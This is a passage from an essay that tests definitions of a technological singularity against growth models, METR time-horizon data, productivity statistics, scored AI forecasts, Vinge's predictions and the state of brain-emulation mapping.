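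In the median case of Roodman's model, output becomes infinite in 2047, and most of the simulated histories reach that point in the decades on either side. Roodman did not believe output would become infinite, but he took the result as a reason to doubt that steady growth is the natural state of the world economy. In versions of the model that include natural resources, the economy can also collapse.

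Recent data fit this model badly. The model requires the growth rate to rise as the economy gets larger, but world output grew by roughly 5 per cent a year in the 1960s and has grown by about 3 per cent in recent decades, although the economy is now several times larger. Roodman acknowledged that the slowdown is hard to reconcile with a model in which each shock is independent of the last. Growth may recover and overshoot, as it has after earlier slow periods, but a falling growth rate was also the first sign that von Foerster's curve had failed.

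The economist William Nordhaus avoided fitting a date and looked for symptoms instead. *Are We Approaching an Economic Singularity?*, which he circulated in 2015 and published in 2021, uses a model in which growth explodes if information and computers can replace labour and other ordinary inputs easily enough. Certain statistics have to start moving in particular directions well beforehand. His main tests were these:

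| What should happen before a singularity | What Nordhaus found |
|---|---|
| Consumers spend a growing share of their money on information as it gets cheaper | Little support |
| Productivity growth speeds up | No, it had slowed |
| Owners of capital receive a rising share of income, eventually almost all of it | Yes, but slowly |
| Capital grows faster and faster relative to output | No |
| Computers and software make up a rising share of capital | Yes, but slowly |
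| Wages grow faster and faster | No |

Nordhaus concluded that the singularity was not near. Even the two trends that were moving toward a singularity would have needed roughly another century to reach the levels at which growth explodes in the model. The wage test looks for rising wages, even though some might expect machines to make workers poor, because each remaining worker in this model has an enormous amount of capital to work with.

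These tests are better than a fitted date in that they can fail now. But Nordhaus's data end before AI models became useful at work, and a new technology can change the trends. The statistics would probably show such a change late, since firms first have to buy the technology and learn to use it.

### METR's time horizons

People now watch METR's time horizon more closely than any other series. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* defines it as the task length, measured by the time a human expert needs, at which an AI agent should succeed at a given rate, usually 50 per cent. To estimate it, METR gives models a large set of tasks, mostly in software, fits a curve of success against task length and finds where the curve crosses 50 per cent.

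Bloom, Broadley and colleagues (2025) introduced the measure in March 2025, when the best horizon was around 50 minutes and had doubled about every seven months since 2019. By 20 November 2026, *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) put the doubling time at about 3.6 months and the horizon of the best public models at up to 27 hours. If the 2025 trend had continued, the horizon would have reached about six hours. Unlike Kurzweil's extrapolation, which was too fast, this one was too slow by a factor of more than four.

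The two doubling times cover different periods and different tasks, so they do not show that AI progress now runs at twice its 2025 speed. In January, METR (2026) enlarged its set from 170 tasks to 228 and more than doubled the number that take a person at least eight hours, from 14 to 31. People had been timed on only 5 of those 31, and the times for the rest were estimates. The revision lowered the horizon of one version of GPT-4 by 57 per cent and raised that of GPT-5 by 55 per cent. As a result, the doubling time since 2023 dropped from 165 days to 131, although the models had not changed. For models since 2024 alone, the revision gave a doubling time of 89 days, which is less than three months and so faster than the November figure. The November update changed the tasks again by adding much longer and more open-ended ones, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon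 Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026).

Whether the data point to a singularity depends on these choices. On a curve like von Foerster's, the doubling time falls linearly and reaches zero at the singularity. If the seven-month doubling time describes early 2022, the middle of the first period, and the 3.6-month one describes early 2026, a straight line through the two points reaches zero around 2030. If the earlier point is instead the 89 days that METR found for models since 2024, the doubling time has increased, and the line never reaches zero. Neither calculation deserves much trust, and anyone who presents the first should explain why they reject the second.

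Single readings are also very uncertain. Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.6, released in February 2026, had an estimated horizon of about 12 hours. Cotra (2026), in *I underestimated AI capabilities (again)*, gives the 95 per cent confidence interval as 5.3 to 66 hours. At a doubling every 3.6 months, that range covers about 13 months of progress. The interval was so wide because the model could already do most of METR's hardest tasks. In *Why it's getting harder to measure AI performance* (Lee, 2026), METR's David Rein asks readers to take the warnings about noise literally, and Lee concludes that the apparent acceleration of those months might be a statistical accident.

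Cotra, who works at METR, predicted in January that the best horizon at the end of the year would be about 24 hours, with 15 and 40 hours as her 20th and 80th percentiles. By March, after Opus 4.6, she called this much too conservative. The November figure of 27 hours is close to her original guess. The new tasks are harder, so the comparison isn't exact, but it illustrates the risk of revising a forecast after one dramatic reading.

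The acceleration that METR reported at Anthropic does not depend on time horizons. METR's researchers spent August to October 2026 studying the company's internal data. According to Infobae's *Anthropic no ha puesto freno a la IA* (2026), they found that Anthropic's models were improving on the company's own index of test results 1.9 times as fast as between March 2024 and October 2025, with a confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. With other uncertainties included, METR thought the true figure could be from 1.3 to 3. It was confident that faster growth in computing power was not the cause. It gave very little weight to polls in which Anthropic's staff guessed that the latest model made them up to 12 times faster.

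This is probably the best evidence that AI progress has sped up, but outsiders cannot check it. Mother Jones' *The AI safety community is increasingly freaked out. Should they be?* (2026) reports that Anthropic removed the most important data to avoid helping competitors. METR itself noted that progress in the comparison period may have been unusually slow, which would exaggerate the speed-up. Hyperbolic growth would also require further speed-ups, each arriving sooner than the last.

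### Horizons on real work

METR's tasks differ from most jobs in ways that favour machines. A computer can score them automatically, they involve no other people or agents, and mistakes along the way rarely have consequences. The results are still some evidence about whether AI will replace large numbers of workers, since a model that could not do tidy tasks would certainly fail at messy ones. Witkin's *Against the METR graph* goes too far in arguing that, because of these differences, we can learn almost nothing about this from the results. But how much worse models do on messy tasks matters, and companies have begun to publish figures that give some idea of this.

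OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates how often AI agents complete the company's own research tasks without help. For tasks that would take a person two to four hours, the success rate rose from 23 per cent in March to 46 per cent in October. For tasks of four to eight hours, it rose from 13 to 35 per cent. The 50 per cent horizon, the task length at which agents succeed half the time, was therefore near two hours on this work in October, while the best public models reached 27 hours on METR's tasks.

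With a curve of the kind METR uses, one can make a rough estimate of how fast this horizon is growing. Fitted to OpenAI's four figures, the curve puts the 50 per cent horizon at about 50 minutes in March and 2 hours 10 minutes in October, a doubling every five months. That is slower than METR's latest figure but faster than its 2025 trend. The 80 per cent horizon, however, comes out at about 13 minutes in March and 16 minutes in October. Agents became much more likely to succeed at long tasks, while the length of task they could do dependably hardly changed. (The second pair of figures lies well outside the range of OpenAI's data, so only the contrast between the two is worth keeping.)

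Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, makes a similar comparison with data from OpenAI and Google and finds that the 80 per cent horizon on real work is falling further behind extrapolations of METR's chart. He concludes that the charts are badly misleading about both current abilities and future growth. His claim about current abilities is well supported if one reads "27 hours" as the length of job an AI can be left to do unsupervised. Whether he is right about future growth depends on the success rate one cares about, because at 50 per cent the growth inside OpenAI looks fast too.

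The November update showed a related weakness. According to Newsroom America, METR asked models to design new tests of AI ability, and its staff found none of the tests useful. The models also did worse than people at scoring philosophical arguments. Both tasks require judgement that is harder to train because it is hard to check automatically.

### Why the economy looks so different

The US Bureau of Labor Statistics reported in November 2026 that output per hour in businesses outside farming was 2.1 per cent higher in the third quarter than a year earlier. That is close to the average since the 1940s and at the low end of the range for the past two years. At this rate productivity doubles every 33 years. The whole economy grew faster, at an annual rate of 4.3 per cent in the quarter, partly because companies spent so much building data centres. This spending counts as output whether or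 not the data centres ever make anyone more productive.

Both series can be right, even though one doubles in under four months and the other in a generation. A time horizon measures what a model can do half the time under test conditions. Productivity measures what the whole workforce produces, including nurses, builders and waiters. Suppose programmers do 2 per cent of all the work in an economy, and AI lets them finish it in half the time. The economy saves 1 per cent of its labour. If AI then reduces programming time to zero, the economy saves another 1 per cent. The time horizon could double many times between those two points, but productivity would gain nothing beyond that second 1 per cent saving unless AI also spread to other work or led to new inventions.

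The need for reliability widens the gap. If an agent fails half the time and nobody can tell which half, someone has to check all its work, which can take nearly as long as doing it. Many employers care about the 80 per cent horizon or an even stricter one, and on OpenAI's figures the 80 per cent horizon has grown much more slowly. As More points out, a new technology also takes a long time to show up in productivity.

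None of this makes either measure the correct one. Capability measures respond early, but they depend heavily on which tasks the testers include. Productivity statistics cover the whole economy and are much harder to influence by choosing tasks, but they could stay normal for years after something important had begun. The readings that would count for or against a singularity are therefore different:

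| Measure | Would count for | Would count against | Latest reading |
|---|---|---|---|
| Time horizon on an unchanged set of tasks | Several doublings in a row, each shorter than the last | A steady doubling time, however short | About 3.6 months, on changed tasks |
| Success on real research work | The 80 per cent horizon grows as fast as the 50 per cent horizon, and both speed up | Dependable work stays limited to short tasks | 46% on tasks of two to four hours |
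| Speed of progress at one company | A second doubling of speed that takes less time than the first | Progress settles at the new speed | 1.9 times the earlier speed |
| US productivity | Growth leaves its post-war range and keeps rising | Growth stays near 2% | 2.1% a year |
| World output | Growth rises as the economy gets larger | Growth stays near 3% or falls | About 3% a year |

A steady doubling time, as in the first row, means exponential growth, even when the horizon in METR's chart doubles every 3.6 months and so grows about tenfold a year. That growth counts as a singularity under the rate definition only for someone who, before looking at the data, chose a threshold growth rate that it meets.

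One good year of productivity growth would prove little. American productivity grew by nearly 3 per cent a year between 1995 and 2004, as companies adopted the internet, and then the growth rate fell back.

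## Testing whether change has become too fast to foresee

Productivity figures and time horizons measure how fast things change, not whether anyone foresaw the change. METR's time horizon has been growing extremely fast, but as long as its doubling time holds, anyone can predict next year's value by extending a straight line on a logarithmic plot.

Slow processes can also be unpredictable. AI Impacts, a research group, gives the example of a pinball bouncing between round disks. Each collision multiplies the uncertainty about the ball's position by about five. After 12 bounces it has grown about 244 million times, so an initial error the size of an atom has become as large as a disk. Nobody can measure the ball's starting position more finely than the size of an atom. If the ball bounced only once a year, people could easily follow the game but still couldn't predict where the ball would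 be in 13 years.

A society could change in the same way. In 1998 the economist Robin Hanson organised a mailing-list debate about Vinge's ideas, and Finney, Hanson and colleagues (1998) preserves some of the posts. One participant, Damien Sullivan, imagined humans dissolving into a soup of freely combining mental abilities. No novelist could tell stories about such a world, but an economist might record only a modest rise in output. Such a change would be a singularity under the horizon definition but not under the rate definition.

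### Vinge's wall

Vinge first encountered the problem as a fiction writer. After publishing a story about artificially raised intelligence in the 1960s, Vinge tried to write something close to a sequel, about the first amplified human. The editor John Campbell rejected it: "Sorry—you can't write this story. Neither can anyone else." *Vingean uncertainty*, an article on reasoning about smarter minds, quotes this from Vinge's account. In the 1993 essay, Vinge wrote that other science-fiction writers were also running into "an opaque wall across the future". Writers who had once set galactic empires millions of years ahead now felt that even an empire of a few planets belonged to a time after humans, and that this time was close.

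The argument behind the image is that forecasters predict history with models of how people behave, and must discard those models once superhuman minds drive events. This is convincing for some models, such as a historian's sense of how governments react to a crisis, but it doesn't follow that every model fails.

The strong event-horizon claim on Yudkowsky's list is meant to close this gap. The claim is that only an equally clever mind could know what a superhuman mind would do. For example, to know where the chess computer Deep Blue would move, you would have to play as well as Deep Blue, and then it would not be better than you.

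The argument works for individual moves but not for results. Deep Blue's programmers could not predict its moves, but they knew it would try to win, and against most opponents they could predict that it would. *Vingean uncertainty* describes an imaginary player, RandomBlue, that picks its moves at random using the probabilities you would assign to Deep Blue's moves. You are equally uncertain about each player's next move, but you should expect Deep Blue to win and RandomBlue to lose, because a surprising move from Deep Blue is probably a good one that you missed. *Belief in Intelligence* gives the example of a passenger who doesn't know the city and can't predict which way a friend will turn at each junction, but can predict that they will reach the airport.

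Both examples depend on knowing the goal. Chess also has a board and rules that the players can't change. If nobody knows what a superhuman mind wants, its skill makes the outcome harder to predict, since it will probably get something nobody else thought of.

### What might hold even for minds nobody can follow

Some participants in the 1998 debate looked for forecasts that don't require knowing a superhuman mind's goals. Hal Finney started from the comparison that people will be to such minds as insects are to people. A butterfly understands nothing about humans, he wrote, but its instincts contain a crude model of the world in which a human is a large animal to avoid, and the model is right often enough to be useful. Lice and cockroaches live successfully alongside people without predicting anything else about them. So people might correctly predict a few simple things about superhuman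 minds without ever understanding the rest.

The comparison is less reassuring than Finney made it sound. The butterfly's instincts for dealing with large animals evolved over a very long time, and insects cope badly with things they did not evolve to handle, as moths do with electric lamps. People might have only a few years to adjust.

Finney thought Hanson's reasoning about selection could supply forecasts of this simple kind. If many superhuman minds compete, those that gather resources and copy themselves will outnumber those that don't, whatever they are thinking. Economics might help similarly, since competitors with scarce resources face prices and trade-offs even if we can't understand what they want. Physics also sets limits, since as far as anyone knows, no mind can send a signal faster than light, however clever it is.

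Hanson also rejected the comparison with animals. He argued that goldfish can't understand people because they can't think abstractly at all, whereas people can, and that groups of people already manage systems no single member understands. This is a good argument that humans could follow an explanation if someone gave them one. It is a weaker argument that they could forecast change, because nobody can explain an idea before having it.

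These constraints mean the future can't be completely unpredictable, but they allow only limited forecasts. Knowing the speed of light, for example, is little help to someone deciding whether to train as an accountant. Whether the horizon definition applies therefore depends on how "usefully" is interpreted and what the forecaster needs to know.

Under questioning, Vinge defended a milder claim than that the future is hidden behind a wall. Finney and colleagues record that he reduced his position to two points, that superhuman intelligence is plausible if progress continues and that the progress it brings would be "qualitatively less understandable" than earlier advances. He also ranked several scenarios by likelihood, which would make no sense if the future were completely hidden. Hanson gave up in some frustration, complaining that this seemed to mean only that big changes would follow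 the arrival of superhuman minds. But the milder claim has the advantage that one can try to measure how much less understandable progress becomes.

### A wall or a moving horizon

Michael Lorrey argued in the same debate that nobody would ever reach the singularity, because people see further ahead as they advance, so the limit of what they can foresee recedes like a horizon. Vinge agreed that someone who had become more than human would see it this way, but kept the word "singularity" because the change might be as large as the one from chimpanzee to human. He also doubted that someone who had changed that much would still be the same person. An embryo becomes a child, but it would be odd to say that the embryo now sees further.

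Kurzweil made a similar concession in his 2002 reply to More, who had distinguished a fixed wall from a moving one. He thought someone would always be able to comprehend the changes of the day, although that someone might be a superintelligence (More and Kurzweil). People who stay as they are could then face a fixed wall even if the wall keeps moving for others.

People can lose some of their foresight and still foresee events up to a later date than before. Suppose they can foresee three doublings in the abilities of AI. When METR's time horizon doubled every 7 months, they could see 21 months ahead. At 3.6 months per doubling, they can see about 11. So someone in March 2025 could see as far as December 2026, and someone in November 2026 can see as far as October 2027. They can see only a little over half as far ahead, but over those 20 months the latest date they can foresee has moved 10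 months later. That date would have moved earlier only if the doubling time had been falling by more than one month every three months.

The growth curve determines whether the limit of foresight is a moving horizon or a fixed wall. If people can always foresee three doublings ahead, then under steady exponential growth that limit moves forward by a month every month, forever. On a hyperbola such as 1/(t₀ − t), which reaches infinity at date t₀, each doubling takes half of the remaining time, so three doublings take seven eighths of it. People can then see seven years ahead when eight years remain, but only seven months ahead when eight months remain. The limit keeps moving towards t₀ but never passes it, so those who believe in a fixed wall and those who believe in a moving horizon could both be right.

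Nobody knows whether people can forecast three doublings ahead. They may manage ten if a trend is steady, or none if it is about to break. The number has to come from past forecasts that someone has scored for accuracy.

### How to measure foresight

A workable test would ask similar forecasters similar questions each year, always about a fixed period ahead, say 12 months. Researchers would compare the forecasters' errors with those of two simple baselines, one assuming that nothing will change and the other that the current trend will continue. If foresight is failing, the forecasters' errors should grow from year to year, and the trend baseline should also predict poorly. If the forecasters do badly but the trend baseline does well, they failed to predict changes that were foreseeable.

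The test needs both the raw errors in people's forecasts and a comparison with a forecast that nothing will change. When change speeds up, the no-change forecast becomes less accurate, so people could seem more skilled by comparison even if they were no more accurate than before.

Forecasts can also be perfectly calibrated without containing any foresight. Someone who gives each of Deep Blue's 20 legal moves a probability of 5 per cent will be calibrated, because moves given 5 per cent will be played 5 per cent of the time, even if the forecaster knows nothing about chess. If a singularity destroyed foresight, good forecasters might likewise stay calibrated while spreading their probabilities more and more evenly.

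Researchers can also measure foresight as a length of time. Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters* describes a 2015 study by Barbara Mellers and colleagues, who found that superforecasters (people with the best records in forecasting competitions) predicted events 300 days ahead as reliably as ordinary forecasters predicted events 60 days ahead. If superforecasters in 2030 were only as reliable at 60 days as those in 2015 were at 300, their horizon would have shrunk to a fifth of its earlier length.

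### What the scored forecasts show

A 2022 tournament on threats to humanity collected forecasts from 169 experts and superforecasters. The Forecasting Research Institute's *What did forecasters get right and wrong* scores the first 38 of the tournament's 172 questions. Superforecasters had given an average probability of 9.7 per cent, and experts 24.6 per cent, to the actual results on three language-model benchmarks and the date when AI reached gold-medal standard at the International Mathematical Olympiad. For the Olympiad result alone, which came in July 2025, the figures were 2.3 and 8.6 per cent.

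The same people overestimated progress in climate technology. The superforecasters' median forecast was that machines would capture 0.32 million tonnes of carbon dioxide from the air in 2024, and the experts' was 0.60 million, but the machines captured 0.01 million. So technology in general had not advanced faster than they expected. Individual forecasters also failed to beat either baseline across all the questions, partly because many questions concerned slow trends or unlikely events. The median of everyone's forecasts was considerably better than most individuals' forecasts, but there was no sign that it beat extrapolating the trend.

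A survey of 421 people about AI in 2025 gives a better view of a single year. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* reports the starting values, the median forecasts and the results. The last column below scores each median forecast against the assumption that nothing would change, where 100 per cent is a perfect forecast and 0 is no better than that assumption.

| Question | Start | Forecast | Result | Error removed |
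|---|---|---|---|---|
| RE-Bench (machine-learning research) | 0.60 | 1.1 | 1.13 | 94% |
| SWE-bench Verified (software repairs) | 55% | 88% | 80.9% | 73% |
| Cybench (cybersecurity) | 35% | 62% | 82% | 57% |
| OSWorld (using a computer) | 24.5% | 60% | 72.6% | 74% |
| FrontierMath (very hard mathematics) | 2% | 40% | 40.7% | 98% |
| Yearly revenue rate of three AI companies | $4.7bn | $16bn | $30.4bn | 44% |
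| Americans who call technology the country's main problem | 0.38% | 2% | 0.625% | Worse than no change |

Some people answered after OpenAI had announced much better scores for its o3 model. Measured from those scores, the figure for SWE-bench Verified falls to 23 per cent, though the one for FrontierMath hardly changes. Even so, these forecasters predicted benchmark results a year ahead quite well, and what AI would do in the world much less well. They were an unusual group, since half of them expected machines to do every job better and more cheaply than people by 2030. But those who expected this to happen later predicted the benchmark results about as well.

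Results from 2026 look worse at first. The Forecasting Research Institute's *Experts and Superforecasters Update Their AI Timelines* (2026) reports a survey from April and May in which a panel predicted the longest task, on METR's measure, that AI would complete with 80 per cent reliability by the end of the year. The median expert said 3.4 hours, up from 1.5 hours when the survey opened. Before the survey closed, METR had measured a model at 3 hours and 6 minutes.

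The panel missed mostly because it had, in effect, used an outdated growth rate. Starting from 1.5 hours on 20 April, doubling every seven months would have given 3.4 hours at the end of December, exactly the experts' median. Doubling every four months, the rate some forecasters were already using that spring, would have given 6.4 hours. Todd had predicted about 6 hours and in October considered this on track (*Recent AI progress wasn’t overhyped. Almost everyone underestimated it*, 2026).

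Todd, who writes about AI forecasting, blames a similar mistake for many of his own misses. In early 2025 it was unclear whether the faster progress since 2024 would last, so he often chose a figure halfway between the old trend and the new one. In August 2025 he forecast a FrontierMath score of 32 per cent for the end of 2026, and most of the panel forecast less. The score had reached 94 per cent by September 2026. The people in Epoch AI's table, who answered more than half a year before Todd, forecast 40 per cent for the end of 2025, which was almost exactly right. So some people foresaw the first part of the rise, while others with more recent information did not.

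Discoveries in mathematics are harder to explain by a wrong slope. Todd cites a December 2024 survey in which more than 1,000 AI researchers gave a median date of 2054 for AI to solve a famous open problem, such as one of the Millennium Prize Problems. *The Longitudinal Expert AI Panel* (Murphy, Rosenberg and colleagues, 2025) reports that the median expert gave a 60 per cent chance that AI would solve a Millennium Prize Problem, or help substantially, by 2040. OpenAI published an AI solution to one of them, the Navier–Stokes problem, in September 2026. Zvi's *AI #196* reports that Claude and Levent Alpoge proved the Riemann hypothesis that November.

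The 60 per cent forecast favoured the correct outcome but expected it far too late. The researchers' median was off by 28 years. Todd had given a 7 per cent chance by the end of 2027. He had wrongly assumed a large gap between solving hard problems with known answers and having new insights. That failed assumption is the closest match in the record to Vinge's idea of a model that forecasters must discard. Forecasters could extrapolate benchmark scores but could not tell from them at what score the discoveries would begin.

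### When machines do the forecasting

Whether change is too fast to foresee depends on who is forecasting, and forecasters now include AI systems. In September 2026 an AI system won the Metaculus Cup, a forecasting tournament, for the first time, and other AI systems came second and fifth. Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* reports that the best systems now equal or beat the best humans on ordinary questions, such as who will win an election. They were still probably worse than superforecasters on conditional questions, such as how the election result would affect the chance of a stock market crash. Conditional questions matter more for deciding what to do.

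Change could become too fast for people to foresee unaided even as machines gave them better forecasts. Someone who relies on a machine with a good record may not understand how it works, but they can still use its forecasts to decide what to do, much as people use weather forecasts.

There may also be a limit that no forecaster can pass, as with the pinball. Astral Codex Ten's *Does Forecasting Have Room At The Top?* discusses a 2010 study in which prediction markets (where people bet on events) beat simple statistical models by only 3 per cent on sports and 6 per cent on film takings, which might mean that little remained to predict. The blog's author puts the chance that AI will forecast far better than the best humans at about 70 per cent, partly because sports leagues work hard to keep matches uncertain. If AI instead stops improving near the human level, the limit probably lies in the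 events themselves and existed long before anyone spoke of a singularity.

### The revisions of November 2026

Forecasts of AI's larger milestones moved abruptly that autumn. The AI Futures Project, which had published a scenario called *AI 2027*, updates its dates every few months, so outsiders can track the changes. *Q1 2026 Timelines Update* (Kokotajlo, Lifland and Halstead, 2026) moved Daniel Kokotajlo's median date for AI that could replace a company's software engineers from late 2029 to mid-2028, partly because he now thought time horizons were doubling every 4 months instead of every 5.5. In August, Lifland, Kokotajlo and Halstead (2026) reported in *Q2.5 2026 Timelines Update* that their dates had become only slightly earlier and that they felt somewhat more confident.

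On 10 November, in *Q3.5 Timelines Update*, Lifland, Halstead and colleagues (2026) all expected AI that could replace the best human AI researchers to arrive in 2027, unless someone deliberately slowed development. Previously even Kokotajlo, who expected it soonest, had given it only an even chance of arriving before 2029. They changed their minds mainly because of METR's findings about the speed-up at Anthropic.

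Sentinel, a forecasting group, also brought its date for superhuman AI forward, from 2031 to about 2028, according to Nextgov/FCW's *"I was seriously wrong"* (2026). Earlier in the year, the podcaster Dwarkesh Patel had thought superintelligence was most of a decade away or more, but in *The avalanche that hit math is coming for AI development* (2026) he expected AI to match the best AI researchers within a couple of years and the best experts in every field by 2030. Ege Erdil, an AI researcher, was more sceptical. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next* (2026), a debate on Patel's podcast, he gave about a 20 per cent chance that an intelligence explosion would produce AI better than any human expert before 2029, and put his median date for full automation at 2040.

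When several forecasters revise their predictions together, their agreement is weaker evidence than it seems, because some of the revisions are not fully independent. Mother Jones describes the people most worried about AI as a small world and calls METR's report the most influential new evidence. Zvi, in *AI #194*, thought people had revised their views too much, though some were making changes they should have made earlier.

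The revisions look more like ordinary error than lost foresight. A forecaster who had reached Vinge's wall would spread the probability over more years. The AI Futures Project instead concentrated it on one year, which suggests considerable confidence in its ability to see ahead. That confidence may be excessive, since three months earlier the same people had felt more confident about a later date.

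The disagreement with Erdil is better evidence that the future is hard to see, since informed people looking at much the same facts differ by more than a decade. But the two dates exaggerate the gap, because full automation is a much larger change than automating AI research. Lifland and colleagues gave a 35 to 65 per cent chance that AI would beat top experts at virtually everything before 2028. Erdil's 20 per cent is for a more comparable event, though it has a later deadline and adds the condition of an intelligence explosion. The views still differ substantially, but neither Erdil nor the AI Futures Project treats the event as absurd or certain.

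Events may not settle the matter quickly either. Suppose one forecaster gives an event a 50 per cent chance of happening by some date and another gives it 20 per cent. If it happens by then, the evidence favours the first by 2.5 to 1, and if it doesn't, the evidence favours the second by only 1.6 to 1 (80 per cent against 50). Zvi makes the same point, expecting mockery if 2027 passes normally. Those who warned about that year should then lose some credibility, but a forecaster who updates honestly will see half of all events happen after the median date.

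### Vinge's symptoms and dates

Vinge listed symptoms that people should see as the singularity approached. One was that the idea itself would become commonplace. By 2026 it had, since heads of large companies were announcing the singularity, but this is weak evidence because false ideas become commonplace too. Another was that automation would reach higher and higher-level jobs until the old predictions of technological unemployment came true. The automation of higher-level work fits mathematics and programming very well. The predicted unemployment had not happened by October 2026, when Todd noted that there were still no large effects on employment or GDP, as he and most other forecasters had expected.

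Vinge also expected radical ideas to become ordinary ever faster. This had once taken decades, but by 1993 it seemed to take more like eighteen months, though Vinge admitted that the impression might just reflect an ageing writer's failing imagination. Todd gives an example consistent with this trend. In July 2025 Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, was one of the few people to predict AI's breakthroughs in mathematics, and Gary Marcus called the forecast "pure fantasy". OpenAI published its Navier–Stokes solution fourteen months later. One well-chosen example is weak evidence, and nobody seems to have measured the delay across many ideas. Another symptom was that artists would come to share the science-fiction writers' difficulty, but there is no count of how many now do.

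Vinge's signs that a singularity is *not* coming are easier to check. Computer hardware would stop improving in the early 2000s because nobody could automate the increasingly complex design work. People would have very powerful machines, but nothing would ever "wake up". In the 1998 debate Vinge ranked a related outcome, in which people never learn to manage the complexity of software, as the second most likely. Hardware kept improving, though more slowly than Kurzweil expected, and by 2026 AI was writing most of the new code at one AI company. These two obstacles did not stop progress where Vinge feared they might.

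Vinge's window for superhuman intelligence, 2005 to 2030, has four years left. The forecasts of the AI Futures Project and Patel fall inside it, and Erdil's median falls ten years after it. The median expert in the Forecasting Research Institute's spring survey also falls outside the window, and did not expect even a milder milestone, AI that outperforms most professionals at desk work, until 2050.

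In the abstract of the 1993 essay, Vinge made a slightly different prediction, that within thirty years people would have "the technological means to create superhuman intelligence". That deadline passed in March 2023, and nobody can yet tell whether he was right. He would be if, for example, engineers built a superhuman mind in 2028 with methods that already existed in 2023.

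## Judging whether a mind has been uploaded and when one might be

A superhuman mind could arrive in 2028 without any human mind having been uploaded, so the uploading definition describes a different event. Nobody has been uploaded so far, and a claim that someone had been would be hard to verify, even though this definition at first looks like the easiest of the four to check. If a company announced that it had uploaded a customer, scientists could try to find out whether the program worked as the customer's brain did. Even if it did, people could reasonably doubt that the program was conscious, or that it was the customer rather than a very good copy.

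### Grades of success

Sandberg and Bostrom (2008) separated these questions in their roadmap, *Whole Brain Emulation*. In their terms, a simulation reproduces what a system does, while an emulation also reproduces the internal causes. The *State of Brain Emulation Report 2025* (Zanichelli, Schons and colleagues, 2025) illustrates the difference with a language model trained on someone's diary. If you ask the model about a childhood memory that the diary leaves out, it will probably make something up. An emulation of the diarist's brain would retrieve the memory, or report that there isn't one.

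The roadmap treats a complete scan and a database of the brain's parts as milestones on the way. Success itself comes in grades, shown here with the kind of evidence that could establish each:

| Grade | What the emulation has to do | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Functional | Produce much of the basic brain activity typical of the species, such as sleeping and waking states | Recordings from real brains |
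| Species-generic | Show the species' full range of behaviour and learning | Behavioural tests |
| Individual | Resemble one particular brain more than any other, with most of its memories and skills | Facts and habits that someone recorded before the scan |
| Social role | Do a person's job or, at the limit, convince people who know the original | Employers and friends |
| Mind | Have the kind of conscious experience the original would have had | Disputed |
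| Personal identity | Continue the original person's existence | Disputed |

Sandberg and Bostrom focused on the first three grades because they considered the others poorly understood and hard to test. Robin Hanson's economy of emulated workers would require only the social-role grade, but the uploading definition of the singularity, as most people understand it, requires the last grade.

Brain emulation depends on an assumption called scale separation, that below some level of detail, smaller events stop mattering. Someone who emulates an old computer copies its bits and ignores the electrons, since a slightly different current still gives the same bit. Turbulent fluids have no such level, because tiny motions can change large ones. If brains have no such level either, emulating them is infeasible. In an informal poll at the Oxford workshop, most participants put the necessary level somewhere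 between neurons that send electrical pulses and the chemistry inside those neurons, but the question remains unsettled.

### From a living brain to a running model

Ideally, researchers start by recording the brain while it is alive, because a wiring diagram shows which cells connect but not how they respond. Nobody has recorded more than 90 per cent of the neurons in any animal at once. In people, surgeons have recorded about 100 neurons at a time with a single probe, usually for 10 to 20 minutes. Zanichelli and colleagues think nobody will ever record every neuron in a human brain, so researchers emulating one would have to infer most of its activity from its structure.

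The next step is to preserve the brain by filling it with chemicals that hold its structure in place. If this happens too late or too unevenly, the finest connections decay beyond recovery. Ariel Zeleznikow-Johnston, a neuroscientist at Monash University, and colleagues asked more than 300 American physicians how likely it was that preservation under the right conditions could keep enough information for a later revival. The median answer was 25.5 per cent, according to Formosa Deportiva's *Afterlife*. According to the same article, Sam Altman paid a $10,000 deposit in 2018 to join the waiting list of Nectome, a start-up that wants to preserve brains for later revival. So he took uploading seriously, even though he doesn't mention it when he talks about the singularity.

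Technicians then cut the brain into slices tens of nanometres (millionths of a millimetre) thick and photograph each slice with an electron microscope. The thinnest axons, the long fibres that carry a neuron's signals, are about 50 nanometres wide. If each slice is 20 nanometres thick, an axon one millimetre long crosses 50,000 images. If software loses track of an axon once in 50,000 images on average, it will trace only about 37 per cent of one-millimetre axons without a mistake, and practically none of those ten centimetres long. A lost or torn slice damages every axon that passes through it.

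Tracing software can wrongly split one neuron into several pieces or merge two neurons into one. People have to find and correct these errors by hand, which has been the most expensive part of the work. E11 Bio, a non-profit research organisation, is trying to avoid the problem by giving each neuron its own combination of proteins. The combination works as a barcode that software can recognise at both ends of an axon, even if a slice in between is missing. In part of a mouse's hippocampus, automatic tracing was eight times more accurate with these barcodes than with a single colour.

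A perfect wiring diagram would still not show how each cell and synapse behaves, because electron microscopes reveal little about the molecules that determine this. Biologists published the wiring diagram of the worm *C. elegans* in 1986. In 2023 Randi and colleagues stimulated the worm's neurons one at a time and measured how signals spread between 23,433 pairs. The signals often took different routes from those the diagram predicted, partly because neurons also release chemicals that act on cells they do not touch.

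When programmers turn the data into equations, they must decide what to leave out. Most models omit the hormones and other chemicals that change how whole brain regions work, and many have fixed connections, so they cannot form long-term memories. The emulation also needs a physical or virtual body to supply sensations and carry out movements.

Comparing the result with the original is hard because small errors grow over time and a real brain would not behave identically twice. Sandberg and Bostrom therefore accept differences smaller than the brain's own random variation. In one current test, ZAPBench, a model receives 10 seconds of activity from more than 70,000 neurons in a young zebrafish and must predict the next 30 seconds. A good score would not prove that the model has the right mechanism, because quite different settings can produce similar activity. A better test is to silence the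 same neurons in the animal and the model and see whether both change in the same way.

### How far the mapping has got

Imaging at a resolution of 10 nanometres, with two bytes for each point, produces 2,000 terabytes of data per cubic millimetre of tissue. The table applies this rate to brains of different sizes and gives the state of the work according to Zanichelli and colleagues.

| | Neurons | Volume in mm³ | Images in terabytes | Wiring mapped | Most neurons recorded at once |
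|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Worm | 300 | 0.002 (whole body) | 4 | All or nearly all, in about ten animals | About 150 |
| Fruit fly | 140,000 | 0.04 | 80 | All, in a female and a male | Tens of thousands |
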